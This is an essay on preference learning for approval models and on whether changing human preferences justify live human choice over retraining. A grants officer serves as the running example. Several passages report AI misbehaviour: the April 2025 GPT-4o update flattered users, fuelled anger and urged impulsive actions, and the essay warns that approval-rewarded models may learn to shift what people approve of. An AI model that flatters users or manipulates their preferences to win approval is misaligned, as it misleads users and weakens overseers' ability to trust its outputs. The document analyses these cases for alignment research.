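# Preference Change After Training as a Reason to Keep Live Human Choice

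## What an approval model learns and what can change afterwards

An approval model is a statistical model that predicts which options a person will approve, based on their past choices or ratings. Developers can pair it with a proposal generator, which searches for options with high predicted approval and presents a few of them. Together they can do much of the work of making a decision, for one person or for a group. But they rely on old evidence, while people's values and circumstances change, and people sometimes think a matter over and change their minds. Staleness is the gap that these changes create over time between the model's predictions and the person's current preferences.

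One response to staleness is live choice, in which the person selects among the proposals at the moment of decision and the selection takes effect. Whether staleness is a good reason for live choice depends on what the model has learned and what has changed since.

### Fitting a score to past choices

Approval models owe most of their method to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect human judgments of a language model's answers, fit a model to those judgments, and then train the language model to score well on it. Judges find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one or hand out calibrated marks, so the data usually consist of pairs with a winner and a loser. The standard way to turn such pairs into scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

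P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here a and b are two options, and P is the probability that the person picks a over b. The function r gives each option a single numerical score. σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the person picks each option half the time. If a scores 1 higher than b, the person picks a 73 per cent of the time, and if a scores 3 higher, 95 per cent of the time.

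The score function r is unknown at the outset, so training searches for the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. It does this by maximising the average of the logarithm of σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if r is a weighted sum of features, this amounts to logistic regression on the differences in features between winner and loser. With language models, developers often take a pretrained model, replace its output layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole model on the pairs.

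The data determine only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would leave each prediction unchanged. A high r therefore does not mean that the person would approve the option in any absolute sense, and the model can still rank five drafts that she would dislike equally. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, similarly notes that the chosen answer in the training labels is often just better than the alternatives on the screen.

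The formula works for one person as well as for a crowd. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate model to each user's own comparisons. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) uses the formula to rank research proposals, a task close to grant-making. It gives each proposal its own strength, computed from its wins and losses, with a tie counted as half a win. This simple version can rank only proposals that have already been compared with others. A proposal generator needs an r that reads the features or text of an option, because it has to score drafts that did not exist when training ended.

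*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes what the fitted r captures for any source of comparisons. If the choice probabilities behind the data have the form the formula requires, the ideal fit reproduces them. Otherwise, it gives the nearest probabilities the formula can express, with more weight on pairs that are compared more often. Both results apply to pairs that appear in the data, so a score for a new kind of draft is an extrapolation from the start.

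A developer estimates the reward function r from judgments made before a cutoff and then holds it fixed. If the judgments stretch over three years, r blends preferences from the whole period rather than capturing those of the final month. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert lists "preferences drift during and after labeling" among the reasons why the assumptions of utility theory fail in RLHF. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) suggest reading the usual two steps, learning a reward model and then optimising it, as pursuing whatever the person wanted at the time of learning.

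### From scores to a short list

The simplest proposal generator uses what RLHF researchers call best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N candidates, r scores each, and the system returns the highest-scoring one, or the top five for a short list. Image generators already do something related. Midjourney shows several pictures for each request, and according to Lambert, companies of this kind use records of which picture the user selected to train their models further.

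If u is what the person really wants, r is the model's score and ε is the model's error, then u = r + ε. Liu and colleagues point out that a model can be accurate on average over past comparisons while a search that selects by score still finds the options it overrates, since these score as high as good ones. A larger N makes such options easier to find. The error also grows over time. Even if r matched a person's preferences perfectly in January, by June ε includes every change since then, and the generator will favour drafts that suit the person's old preferences over drafts that suit their current ones.

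### A grants officer in June

For example, a grants officer at a foundation divides a fixed sum among applicants. Until January, she compared pairs of draft budgets and said which she preferred, and a developer fitted the approval model r to her answers. In June, the generator writes two hundred drafts, r ranks them, and she picks one of the top five.

Suppose r depends on only two features, each running from 0 to 1. The first is the track record of the funded groups, measured by results on the foundation's earlier grants. The second is the share of the money that goes to small organisations. Her choices up to January give these features weights of 3 and 1. Draft A has 0.9 for track record and 0.2 for small organisations, so it scores 2.9. Draft B has 0.6 and 0.7, so it scores 2.5. The model therefore gives A a 60 per cent chance of beating B, but in June she picks B.

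She may have picked B because she has come to care more about small organisations. This is **value change**, in which she ranks the same options differently although the relevant facts have not changed. If her weights are now 2 and 3, A scores 2.4 and B scores 3.3, and the true chance that she prefers A is 29 per cent, about half of what the model predicts.

The standard account in economics and political science, which *A model of non-informational preference change* sets out to replace, holds that a person's fundamental preferences never change and that she ranks options differently only because of new information. If so, an approval model with a good picture of her fundamental preferences and all the information she has would never go out of date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives four arguments against this account. Many successful explanations of behaviour,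 such as those based on habit or social imitation, treat preferences as changing. Behaviour changes as the body does, for example with hormones and age. Most people can recall their own tastes changing. And self-restraint makes little sense unless a person can plan for, and shape, what she will want later. None of these is proof, since a defender of the standard account can redescribe each case as learning, but the redescriptions become strained. *A model of non-informational preference change* offers a more natural explanation, in which options have many dimensions, only some of them influence a person's preferences, and which ones do can change. The officer, for example, saw the size of the grantees in every budget she read last year, but it had little influence on her then.

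In June, the evidence that her values have changed may be in something she has said or written, such as a remark at a board meeting or an email to a colleague, or in records of her other decisions since January. If she has told nobody and decided nothing, only she has the evidence, though she could report it if someone asked.

A **change of circumstances** gives her a different reason to pick B. Her values haven't changed since January, but one of the grantees, a youth shelter, has lost its other funder. Draft A gives the shelter a small top-up, and draft B covers its core costs. The top-up was plenty in January, but with only that money in June, the shelter will close. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey described changes of this sort with conditional preferences. The preferences a person has on the supposition that something is true become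 her actual preferences once she accepts that it is true. If someone had asked her in January, the officer could have said that she would prefer B should the shelter lose its other funder.

The information is a fact about the world, and it usually appears in records such as the shelter's accounts or a letter from the departing funder. A system with access to the records may have it before she does. Whether the old r can use it depends on r's inputs. The full score is r(x, y), where x is the context and y is the option. If the developer included each grantee's other income in x, and the January comparisons included groups with no other funder, the old r may rank the June drafts correctly as soon as someone updates x. If the inputs never included other income, the shelter's loss of its funder doesn't change the scores.

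Now suppose that neither her values nor the shelter's finances had changed by the June morning. She reads the five drafts side by side and notices that groups new to the foundation do badly in all of them. Her track-record criterion counts results on the foundation's own grants, so it favors groups the foundation has funded before. She thinks about this, decides that it is unfair, and drops the criterion. This is **reflective revision**, a change of ranking that a person makes after weighing reasons, and endorses. The revision did not exist before she read the drafts, so no record contained it and she could not have reported it if asked.

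Studies of people who grade the output of language models have found much the same thing. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine software developers graded how well a model had extracted names from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two began by failing any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One participant twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades, so those grades did not reflect the participant's actual judgment. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a user scoring medical cases noticed that the same blood loss is more serious in a child, and added the patient's age to the existing criterion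 for blood loss. The user presumably knew this already, but added it to the criteria only after seeing a case. Participants in *iRULER* (2026) found logical flaws in their own rubrics by applying them to samples of writing.

These people were marking texts rather than dividing money. They made their revisions within a single sitting, which matters for staleness because even an approval model fitted that morning would have missed them. People can revise their preferences further over months of reading and arguing, but some reflective revision doesn't depend on time passing.

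*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the question of whether people who change their criteria in front of concrete outputs have really changed their view or are only responding to features of those outputs. In that study, some themes became rarer in people's criteria once they had outputs in front of them, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. The grants officer's next batch, in September, would be a test. If she still rejects the old criterion with different drafts in front of her, she has revised it, but if she goes back to it, she was only responding to the June drafts.

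She may also have picked B for no lasting reason, perhaps because she was tired or B had the clearer summary page. **Choice noise** is variation in choices that reflects mood, inattention or wording rather than lasting change. The formula allows for this noise, so even with her January scores unchanged, she would pick B over A 40 per cent of the time. Under the changed weights she would pick B 71 per cent of the time, which is less than twice as often, so a single choice of B is weak evidence that her weights have changed.

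*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works out when noise in the training data averages out. It lets the score depend on the judge's state, such as mood or fatigue, so the fitted model matches an average over the states in which people made their choices. The effects of these states fade as choices accumulate if the states vary independently around a stable preference, but averaging does not remove the effect of a state that prevails for a long stretch and pushes judgments in the same direction. Suppose the officer made most of her recorded choices during an audit, when she was anxious to avoid risk. Then r includes the effect of that anxiety, and her relaxed choices in June look like a change of values. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have not measured the effect. Preference data usually lacks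 a record of the judge's state at the time, which is the evidence needed to settle a particular case.

So her choice of B is compatible with all four explanations. In practice several will be at work at once, and the choice does not reveal which. The foundation can respond to the gap in four ways. It can rely on live choice and let her selection among the five drafts take effect. It can retrain, refitting r with newer judgments at intervals or continually. It can use an in-context update, which adds the funder's letter or her remarks about small organisations to the model's input without changing the weights. Or it can have a system predict the verdict she would give today if she read the drafts, and act on the prediction without asking her.

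## The case for live choice

Live choice takes more of the grants officer's time than the alternatives, because she has to read five drafts and pick one every time the foundation divides its money. To justify that time, her choice must supply something that newer training data or a better prediction would not. The argument that it does rests on three claims: people's values change, situations arise that no training case covered, and people form some preferences only when they face the actual options.

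### Moving values and new situations

An approval model contains nothing from after its cutoff, and its scores don't show what is missing. In January, r gave a 60 per cent chance that the officer would prefer draft A to draft B. In June it still gives 60 per cent, even if her values have changed. The figure is based on her old choices and doesn't move towards 50 as the data age. So a developer who refers only the uncertain cases to her will miss those where the score is far from 50 per cent but out of date. If she chooses every time, the developer can catch a change without first suspecting one.

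New situations cause trouble even if her values don't change. She could have said in January what she would want if the youth shelter lost its other funder, but only if someone had thought to ask. With twenty grantees that may each keep or lose another funder, there are more than a million combinations. A model with other income among its inputs doesn't need an answer for each one, because it can learn what losing a funder means in general. The harder cases involve facts that nobody thought to include, such as a plan to build a road through the shelter's site. A model that reads text can take a sentence about the road as input, but it then scores the resulting draft by extrapolating from comparisons in which nothing similar happened.

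Jain and Bridgers (2024), of Google DeepMind's Rater Assist team, which studies how AI can help people judge the output of other AI systems, argued in a December post, *Human-AI Complementarity*, that people will probably have to keep giving input because human values keep evolving. They added that human values define a slice of data on which humans are by definition more accurate than any AI. The team expected AI to become quite good at predicting what people would want in unfamiliar cases, but thought it unlikely to manage this in completely new situations unless someone consulted them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) repeated the claim about the slice of data in a paper with the same title, but defined the slice by "human preferences" instead of "human values".

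The paper's experiments don't test this claim about values. They are about fact-checking, where a sentence's accuracy doesn't depend on what the rater prefers. The paper argues for the claim instead, and the strength of the argument depends on what "by definition" means, which the team later had to explain.

### Preferences formed at the point of choice

The argument so far has assumed that the officer has a ranking that the model lacks. But she may have no ranking of the June drafts until she reads them, in which case no earlier record could contain it.

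*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of psychological experiments that support this possibility. In one, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. In a typical pair, the safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth nine chips on average, or $2.25.

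Participants first chose between the safe bet and the long shot, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two about equally often, but priced the long shot higher about 88 per cent of the time. Of those who had chosen the safe bet, 87 per cent put a higher price on the long shot, reversing their earlier ranking. Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards too little, while people who choose pay more attention to the chances of winning and losing.

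The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen reasons why these reversals might not matter to economics and ran a study designed to address them, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A foundation that divides its money a few times a year has little of these.

Reversals also occur in decisions closer to grant-making. When asked to choose between two highway safety programmes, 67 per cent of people picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have picked the programme that saved more lives. In general, the attribute that people consider most important gets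 more weight when they choose than when they match one option to another.

Slovic concludes that in important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar decisions, people construct their preferences "on the spot" instead of reading them off a master list. In *The Construction of Preference*, a later collection of this research, Lichtenstein and Slovic add that people use whatever cues are available, even misleading ones. If that is right, the officer's January comparisons recorded preferences she constructed from the January drafts, in the format in which she saw them, rather than a ranking she already had. The June drafts could lead her to construct different ones, even if no time had passed.

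The model may still be able to predict the preference she will construct. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted the reversals before they ran the experiments, and designed the bets to produce them. If people construct preferences in regular ways, a preference can be easy to forecast even if it doesn't exist until the moment of choice. An approval model trained on choices should even learn the extra weight that choosing gives to the most important attribute, because its training data reflects that weight.

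Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted temporarily as they made a decision. The shifts had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. The researchers suggest that people construct preferences for the decision at hand, without binding themselves in later ones. If so, this supports live choice, because the preferences the officer constructed for January's decision were never meant to guide June's. But people in these experiments returned to a baseline, and a model fitted to many sittings might estimate that baseline well. If her June preference will disappear within hours and the grants run for a year, the baseline may be the better guide.

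The philosopher Ruth Chang makes a version of the argument that would hold even if prediction were perfect. Her *Human in the Loop!* is about hard choices, in which each option is better in some respects, neither is better overall, and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par", as in the choice between becoming a physician and becoming an architect. A score function cannot represent this relation, because either two numbers are equal or one is larger. If r gives two drafts the same score, a system acting for the officer might as well toss a coin. Chang thinks a coin toss is acceptable when the options are uncertain or cannot be compared, but that the options themselves never justify one when they are on a par.

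In Chang's view, people instead commit to an option. According to Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang argued in a February 2025 lecture that committing to an option makes it more valuable than it was before, and so shapes the values the person will have from then on. Someone who commits to a partner, for instance, makes him the best person to spend their life with. A machine may predict the commitment, but if the person never makes it, the machine's values and the person's diverge. Suppose drafts A and B are on a par, and the system correctly predicts that the officer would commit to small organisations. It funds B without asking her. The small organisations get their money, but she has made no commitment, and in September she has no more reason to favour them than she had in June.

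Chang's argument requires parity to be a real and distinct relation. If hard choices are only cases of uncertainty or vagueness, she would herself allow the coin toss. The argument also applies only to hard choices. Chang accepts that machines will make many decisions for people, and in an interview in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) she proposes teaching them to recognise the hard ones and hand those over. The argument has little to do with staleness. It would apply just as well on the day training ended, because in Chang's view the act of choosing matters regardless of what the choice reveals.

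### Experiences that change the chooser

Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, describes a decision in which the person can't know her future preferences. A childless woman is deciding whether to have a child. As parenting guides recommend, she imagines what having a child would be like and compares this with a life without children. Under the usual theory of rational choice, she should multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the act with the highest total.

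Paul argues that she can't do this, because she has no value to put on the main outcome. Paul compares her to Mary, a character invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson, who knows all the science of colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Until Mary sees something red, she doesn't know what seeing red is like, so she can't say how much she would enjoy it. Similarly, other people's accounts or an afternoon with a nephew can't teach someone what having a first child is like. Rules for choosing under ignorance don't help either. For example, to pick the act whose worst outcome is least bad, she would still need to know how bad each outcome would be. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, because it teaches something that cannot practically be learned in any other way. It is often also personally transformative, which means it may replace a person's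 core preferences with very different ones.

The woman could set her own feelings aside and decide from statistics. Paul imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but stays childless because the statistics suggest that people without children do better on average. Paul finds this way of deciding bizarre, though it meets the standard of rationality that deciding by imagining the outcome does not. A system that acts on data about similar people, without asking the person concerned, puts that person in Sally's position.

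Paul's argument supports the claim that values change better than it supports live choice. A woman deciding for herself whether to have a child lacks the same knowledge as a system choosing for her. She will learn what the outcome is worth by living with it, months after the decision, and having the options in front of her doesn't let her learn this sooner. An approval model fitted to her choices before the birth may describe preferences she no longer has. Comparisons made a year after the birth could reveal her new preferences, but her earlier choices could not have.

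Sharadin (2015), in the same journal, calls Paul's argument mistaken, and the statistician Andrew Gelman, in *My thoughts on L. A. Paul’s “Transformative Experience”* (2025), stands by his 2013 view that people can decide rationally whether to become parents. The consequence for approval models doesn't depend on who is right, because it requires only that parenthood can change what people prefer.

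### From fresh input to live choice

Charlie Steiner, a commenter, objected to the Rater Assist team's claim that people are accurate by definition, pointing out that they give different answers in different contexts and sometimes disagree with their own answers on reflection. Bridgers replied for the team that "accuracy" was perhaps a misleading word, and that they could have said humans are "definitionally the source of information about human values", even if the information is hard to get. Bridgers argued that something is a human value only if humans hold it, and that an action no human would endorse under the best conditions isn't in line with human values. Steiner accepted that humans are the source, but added that a system able to predict a committee's verdict doesn't need to convene the committee.

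In a further reply, the team said that its argument concerned human involvement in training, evaluation and monitoring more than real-time decisions during deployment. If an evaluation showed that an AI had learned people's values accurately, further human input could be more limited, though some would probably have to continue because values change. The team gave the example of writing a constitution for an AI, in which people answer questions and deliberate, the AI turns their answers into a draft, and people criticise the draft until they are satisfied. Jain and colleagues likewise expect that human input may in future go into training AI raters or writing the rules that an AI follows, which, like drafting a constitution, does not involve people picking from a list at the moment of decision.

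The team's claim therefore supports fresh human input but doesn't yet support live choice. That humans are the source of information about their values tells a developer whom to ask, but not when. The officer's January comparisons, a new batch every quarter and her pick in June all come from her. That values evolve means that the January comparisons will eventually go out of date. It doesn't mean that the replacement has to arrive at the moment of decision, or that it has to settle the decision. To get that far, the argument needs four premises:

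1. A relevant change has occurred since the last update.
2. The system cannot learn of the change more cheaply than by having the person choose.
3. The person's choice expresses the change, and the change ought to count.
4. The list contains an option that serves the change.

All four conditions have to hold. If nothing relevant has changed, the officer's choice adds only noise, which can lead her to a draft that suits her less. If the system can learn of the change more easily in another way, the foundation should use that way and save her the reading. And if her choice doesn't express the change, or no draft on the list serves it, even a careful choice will send the money to the wrong place.

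Premises 1 and 4 are also in tension, because the five drafts were selected using the same January scores that don't match what she wants now. A small change in her values does little harm and leaves good options on the list. A large change makes her choice much more valuable, but also makes the list less likely to contain what she wants.

Recent experiments raise a doubt about premise 3. Jain and colleagues tested ten versions of an AI assistant with people fact-checking sentences the AI was unsure about. People who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict did best when the verdict was right, but followed it too readily when it was wrong, so they gained nothing overall. Showing people only search results and selected quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. In a later round, more practised raters were less accurate when shown the AI's verdicts and confidence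 than when working alone. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks in six domains. With the kinds of assistance they tested, raters corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even when their overall accuracy rose.

These results apply to the officer's preferences only by analogy, because her preferences have no external standard like the one for accuracy on these tasks. But a list with the highest-scoring draft at the top also shows her which draft a model scores highest. If she leans towards that draft, her selection will understate how much her preferences have changed since January. Even if the foundation hides the scores and shuffles the order, r still determines which five drafts she sees.

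### The officer's three changes

The first case is the **value change**, in which her weights for track record and small organisations have gone from 3 and 1 to 2 and 3. This is a relevant change, so premise 1 holds. Premise 2 is less secure, because she might have mentioned the change in an email, and if not, someone could ask her. Asking takes somewhat more effort than it seems, though, because the highway safety study suggests that if she describes her trade-offs with numbers, they may imply a different ranking from the one she would choose. To stand in for her choice, a question has to be a choice itself, perhaps between a few pairs of short summaries.

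The weakest premise is that the list contains an option that suits her changed preferences. Draft B is on the list, and it now suits her better than A. But suppose one of the two hundred drafts, C, has 0.3 for track record and gives all the money to small organisations. C scores 3.6 by her new weights, more than B's 3.3. By the January weights it scores only 1.9, against 2.9 for A and 2.5 for B, so it could easily miss the top five. Live choice would then let her switch from A to B, but she would never see C. If she had made a few fresh comparisons before the search, the generator might have found it.

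In the **change of circumstances** case, where the shelter has lost its other funder, premise 2 is the weakest, because a system with access to the records may learn of the loss before she does. Her choice can only express what she knows. If the departing funder's letter is in a colleague's inbox, she may pick draft A, with its small top-up, and the shelter will close even though a human made the decision. Live choice does better when she has heard the news but it isn't in any record, for instance because the shelter's director phoned her that morning. Even then, a one-line note to the system might be enough if r can use it, and the generator could then write drafts that take the shelter's problem into account.

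Reflective revision is the strongest support for the first two premises. The officer dropped the track-record criterion only while she was reading the drafts, so the change came after any update the developer could have made. Unless the system could predict how she would revise her criteria, it had no easier way to learn of the change than to show her some drafts.

But premise 3 is at its weakest here. Her pick of B could as easily be choice noise as a sign that she has dropped a criterion. It is also unclear whether her new view should count yet, since it is an hour old and Simon and colleagues found that preferences formed while deciding can fade within minutes. Her next batch, in September, could settle this, but the money will have gone out by then.

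Premise 4 is also doubtful. Her objection was that groups new to the foundation do badly in all five drafts, and she can't correct a fault that all five share by choosing among them. B is only the least bad by her new standard. To act on what she has realised, she would have to tell someone what is wrong with the list and ask for another, and the generator would need a score function that no longer rewards groups for having a record with the foundation.

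## The case for retraining on fresh judgments

Retraining is the obvious way to try to learn what has changed since January without having the grants officer read five drafts every time the foundation divides its money. Every month or quarter, she compares a batch of drafts, a developer refits the approval model r, and the generator searches with the new scores. The evidence still comes from her, but she provides it before the foundation has a decision to make.

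Retraining acts before the search, so unlike live choice, it can also add draft C to the list she reads. That draft suits her new weights but scores poorly on her old ones.

### One cycle

A retraining cycle starts with new judgments. The officer might compare twenty pairs of drafts from the generator's recent output, because old comparisons are a poor guide to new kinds of draft. The developer then decides how much the officer's earlier comparisons should count. Twenty pairs alone are too few for a reliable fit, but if every old answer counts as much as a new one, years of old answers will outweigh this month's.

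The developer can then refit the two-feature model from scratch in seconds. Developers of large models usually continue training from the existing weights, and the new data can overwrite what the model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *LifeAlign* (2025) counters this by storing a condensed record of earlier preferences and training selectively on new ones.

Before using the new r, the developer checks whether it predicts comparisons held back from the latest batch better than the old r did, and whether the five drafts it now ranks highest look sensible. If it passes both checks, it replaces the old r and helps select drafts for the next batch.

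Much preference training is done without deciding what to do with old judgments. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that RLHF assumes stable preferences, and so does direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without fitting a separate score function. As late as January 2026, the review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) called the interaction between preference learning and continual learning largely unexplored.

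### Discounting judgments by age

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, took a method from research on sequential decisions and applied it to DPO. A judgment that is t periods old gets the weight γ^t, where γ lies between 0 and 1. For an approval model, training then looks for the r that maximises

Σ γ^t · log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

over all recorded pairs. With γ = 1, this is the ordinary fit. With monthly batches and γ = 0.9, this month's comparisons count in full and those from a year ago count 28 per cent. The weights of all the months together never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10, so however long the officer's history, r learns from about ten months' worth of data.

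The choice of γ trades lag against noise. Suppose she has compared twenty pairs a month for years, and her weights moved from 3 and 1 to 2 and 3 at the start of March. By the June decision, the developer has three batches from after the change. The refitted r is roughly a weighted average of her old and new preferences, and the table uses that approximation.

| γ | Months of data in effect | Weight on judgments since March | Random error, compared with γ = 0.9 | Draft ranked higher |
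|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 2.5 times | B |
| 0.8 | 5 | 49% | 1.5 times | B |
| 0.9 | 10 | 27% | same | A, narrowly |
| 0.95 | 20 | 14% | 0.7 times | A |

At γ = 0.9, the model still scores A higher three months after she stopped preferring it, and the order reverses only after a fourth batch. At γ = 0.5, the scores nearly match her current preference, but they depend on so little data that judgments she made while tired one afternoon in May can shift them noticeably.

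Son and colleagues split the error in the same way, into a learning part, caused by too little data, and a tracking part, caused by changes in preferences. Their theoretical analysis balances the two by setting γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), where B is the total distance the true weights have moved, d is the number of features and T is the number of periods. The officer's weights moved by about 2.2, so with two features and three years of monthly data, γ should be about 0.82. But the formula requires the developer to already know B, and the point of retraining was to find out how much the officer's preferences had changed. A rough guess may be good enough, since in a simulation with known preferences, values of γ between 0.5 and 0.9 all ended up about equally accurate.

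Drift also makes data less valuable. In Son and colleagues' guarantee, halving the error takes sixteen times as many comparisons, rather than the four times required in standard guarantees for stable preferences.

They then tested the method on a version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, with data spread over a hundred time steps. In one dataset, one automatic scorer labelled the pairs up to a certain date and another labelled them afterwards. When the change came late and reversed almost every label, discounting beat ordinary training by as much as 20 per cent, because ordinary training had mostly learned the old labels. When the two scorers disagreed on 70 per cent of pairs or fewer, ordinary training generally did about as well. In another dataset, the answers to opinion questions shifted gradually from American ones to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Discounting got more than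 60 per cent of the final preferences right, and ordinary training about 55 per cent. Adding the date of each judgment to the prompt, without discounting, hardly helped.

The researchers created all these shifts themselves. For one dataset, they set γ using the date of the change, which they had chosen. A developer doesn't know that date when users change their minds unannounced.

### Forgetting only what has changed

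Discounting reduces the weight of all old answers at the same rate. If the officer changes her mind only about small organisations, her old answers about track record lose weight just as quickly, and she has to keep repeating them.

In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) describe a system designed to forget selectively. It keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user. When an error exceeds that average, the system lowers its confidence in the features involved and leaves the rest alone. It also shows that user more varied options until its predictions improve. They tested it on data from 1,500 people who had rated answers from 21 language models, after artificially changing some of these people's preferences. It beat discounting and sliding windows, which drop all data older than a fixed age, by 3 to 10 points. A model not updated after the change scored 0.480,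 below the 0.537 scored by picking answers at random.

Responding quickly to errors also makes the system sensitive to noise. In this setup, the latest error makes up 70 per cent of the running average, so a single bad prediction is enough to make the system experiment more. Choice noise produces bad predictions just as preference change does. One distracted session could therefore lead to a more experimental list for the officer next time, though a few accurate predictions would reverse the effect.

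Old judgments can also be corrected instead of given less weight. *ARF-RLHF* (Zhang, 2025) uses a small model to estimate, from a user's next message, whether the user liked the previous answer. This model is right 70 to 76 per cent of the time on labelled test sets. A second model learns to predict these estimates and rescores stored examples as it continues to update.

Zhang tested whether this second model could follow changing preferences by feeding it data with a new bias every 500 steps, moving from general instructions to school mathematics, commonsense questions and chat. Once more than two biases overlapped, Zhang reversed the earliest. After the reversals, the model's score for the instruction data fell by 9.4 per cent, as it should have, but without the re-marking it rose by 7.8 per cent.

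A second experiment measured the effect of forgetting. Training only on new data raised accuracy on mathematics from 53.5 to 60.6 per cent, but lowered accuracy on a broad set of emotional messages from 73.8 to 59.3 per cent. When Zhang drew on old data half the time, accuracy was 56.4 per cent on mathematics and 70.9 per cent on the emotional messages.

Zhang created the preference shifts in the tracking test artificially, and lists the lack of evaluation by real people among the method's limitations. The test shows that the model can follow a complete reversal when it has plenty of data, but people's preferences often change only partly, with only a few remarks as evidence.

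### How often products now update

Some developers have made the cycle very short. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or reject. Cursor's Shomil Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and that rolling out a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and making no suggestion scores 0, so the model should make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The retrained model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

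*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar cycle for Composer, Cursor's model for larger programming tasks. Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into reward signals, adjusts all the model's weights, runs the updated model through its test suites and deploys it if nothing important has got worse. This takes about five hours, so Composer can change several times a day.

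These are Cursor's own figures. According to Jain, most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' judgments and release a new model every few months. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for Copilot's edit suggestions, but it tests them offline and with engineers at GitHub and Microsoft before releasing the most promising ones to a small share of users.

Retraining every five hours would be frequent enough for almost any change in the officer's values, but Cursor can learn something in that time because it has an enormous number of users. Jackson and colleagues call the training signal noisy and say it takes large batches to make progress. The officer's live choices would not fill even a small batch. A developer would need about seventeen of her choices between A and B to detect that her chance of picking B had risen from 40 to 71 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk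 of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real change. At four decisions a year, that would take more than four years, so retraining for her depends on extra comparisons collected for the purpose.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Fresh judgments can also make a model worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began fully restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

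The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The assessment did not measure how much the ratings contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

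The checking step also failed. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users and later called that the wrong decision. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied heavily on the same immediate reactions that the training had rewarded.

The ratings were recent, so staleness did not cause the episode. They recorded how people felt about an answer just after reading it, and *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that such judgments can mislead when an answer's consequences arrive later. The officer's monthly comparisons and her live choice both have this weakness, because she judges a budget long before anyone knows what the grants achieved. The episode therefore doesn't favour live choice over retraining.

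Developers can wait for a slower signal. Cursor tracks whether Composer's edits stay in the code, and GitHub's *The road to better completions* counts the characters that programmers accept and then keep. For grants, though, the equivalent signal might take a year, and a model trained on it would lag by at least that long. Judgments informed by results are therefore older. Whether the signal is fast or slow, a model rewarded for approval may also learn to influence what people approve of.

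### A human in the counterfactual loop

Cursor learns from every user at every step. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a scheme, proposed by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that needs far fewer judgments. Whenever the system needs a human verdict, there is a small random chance that it consults a person. Either way, it acts on its prediction of what the person would say if consulted. The real answer can come long after the decision and helps improve later predictions. With Christiano's illustrative probability of 0.001 per cent, a million decisions yield about ten consultations.

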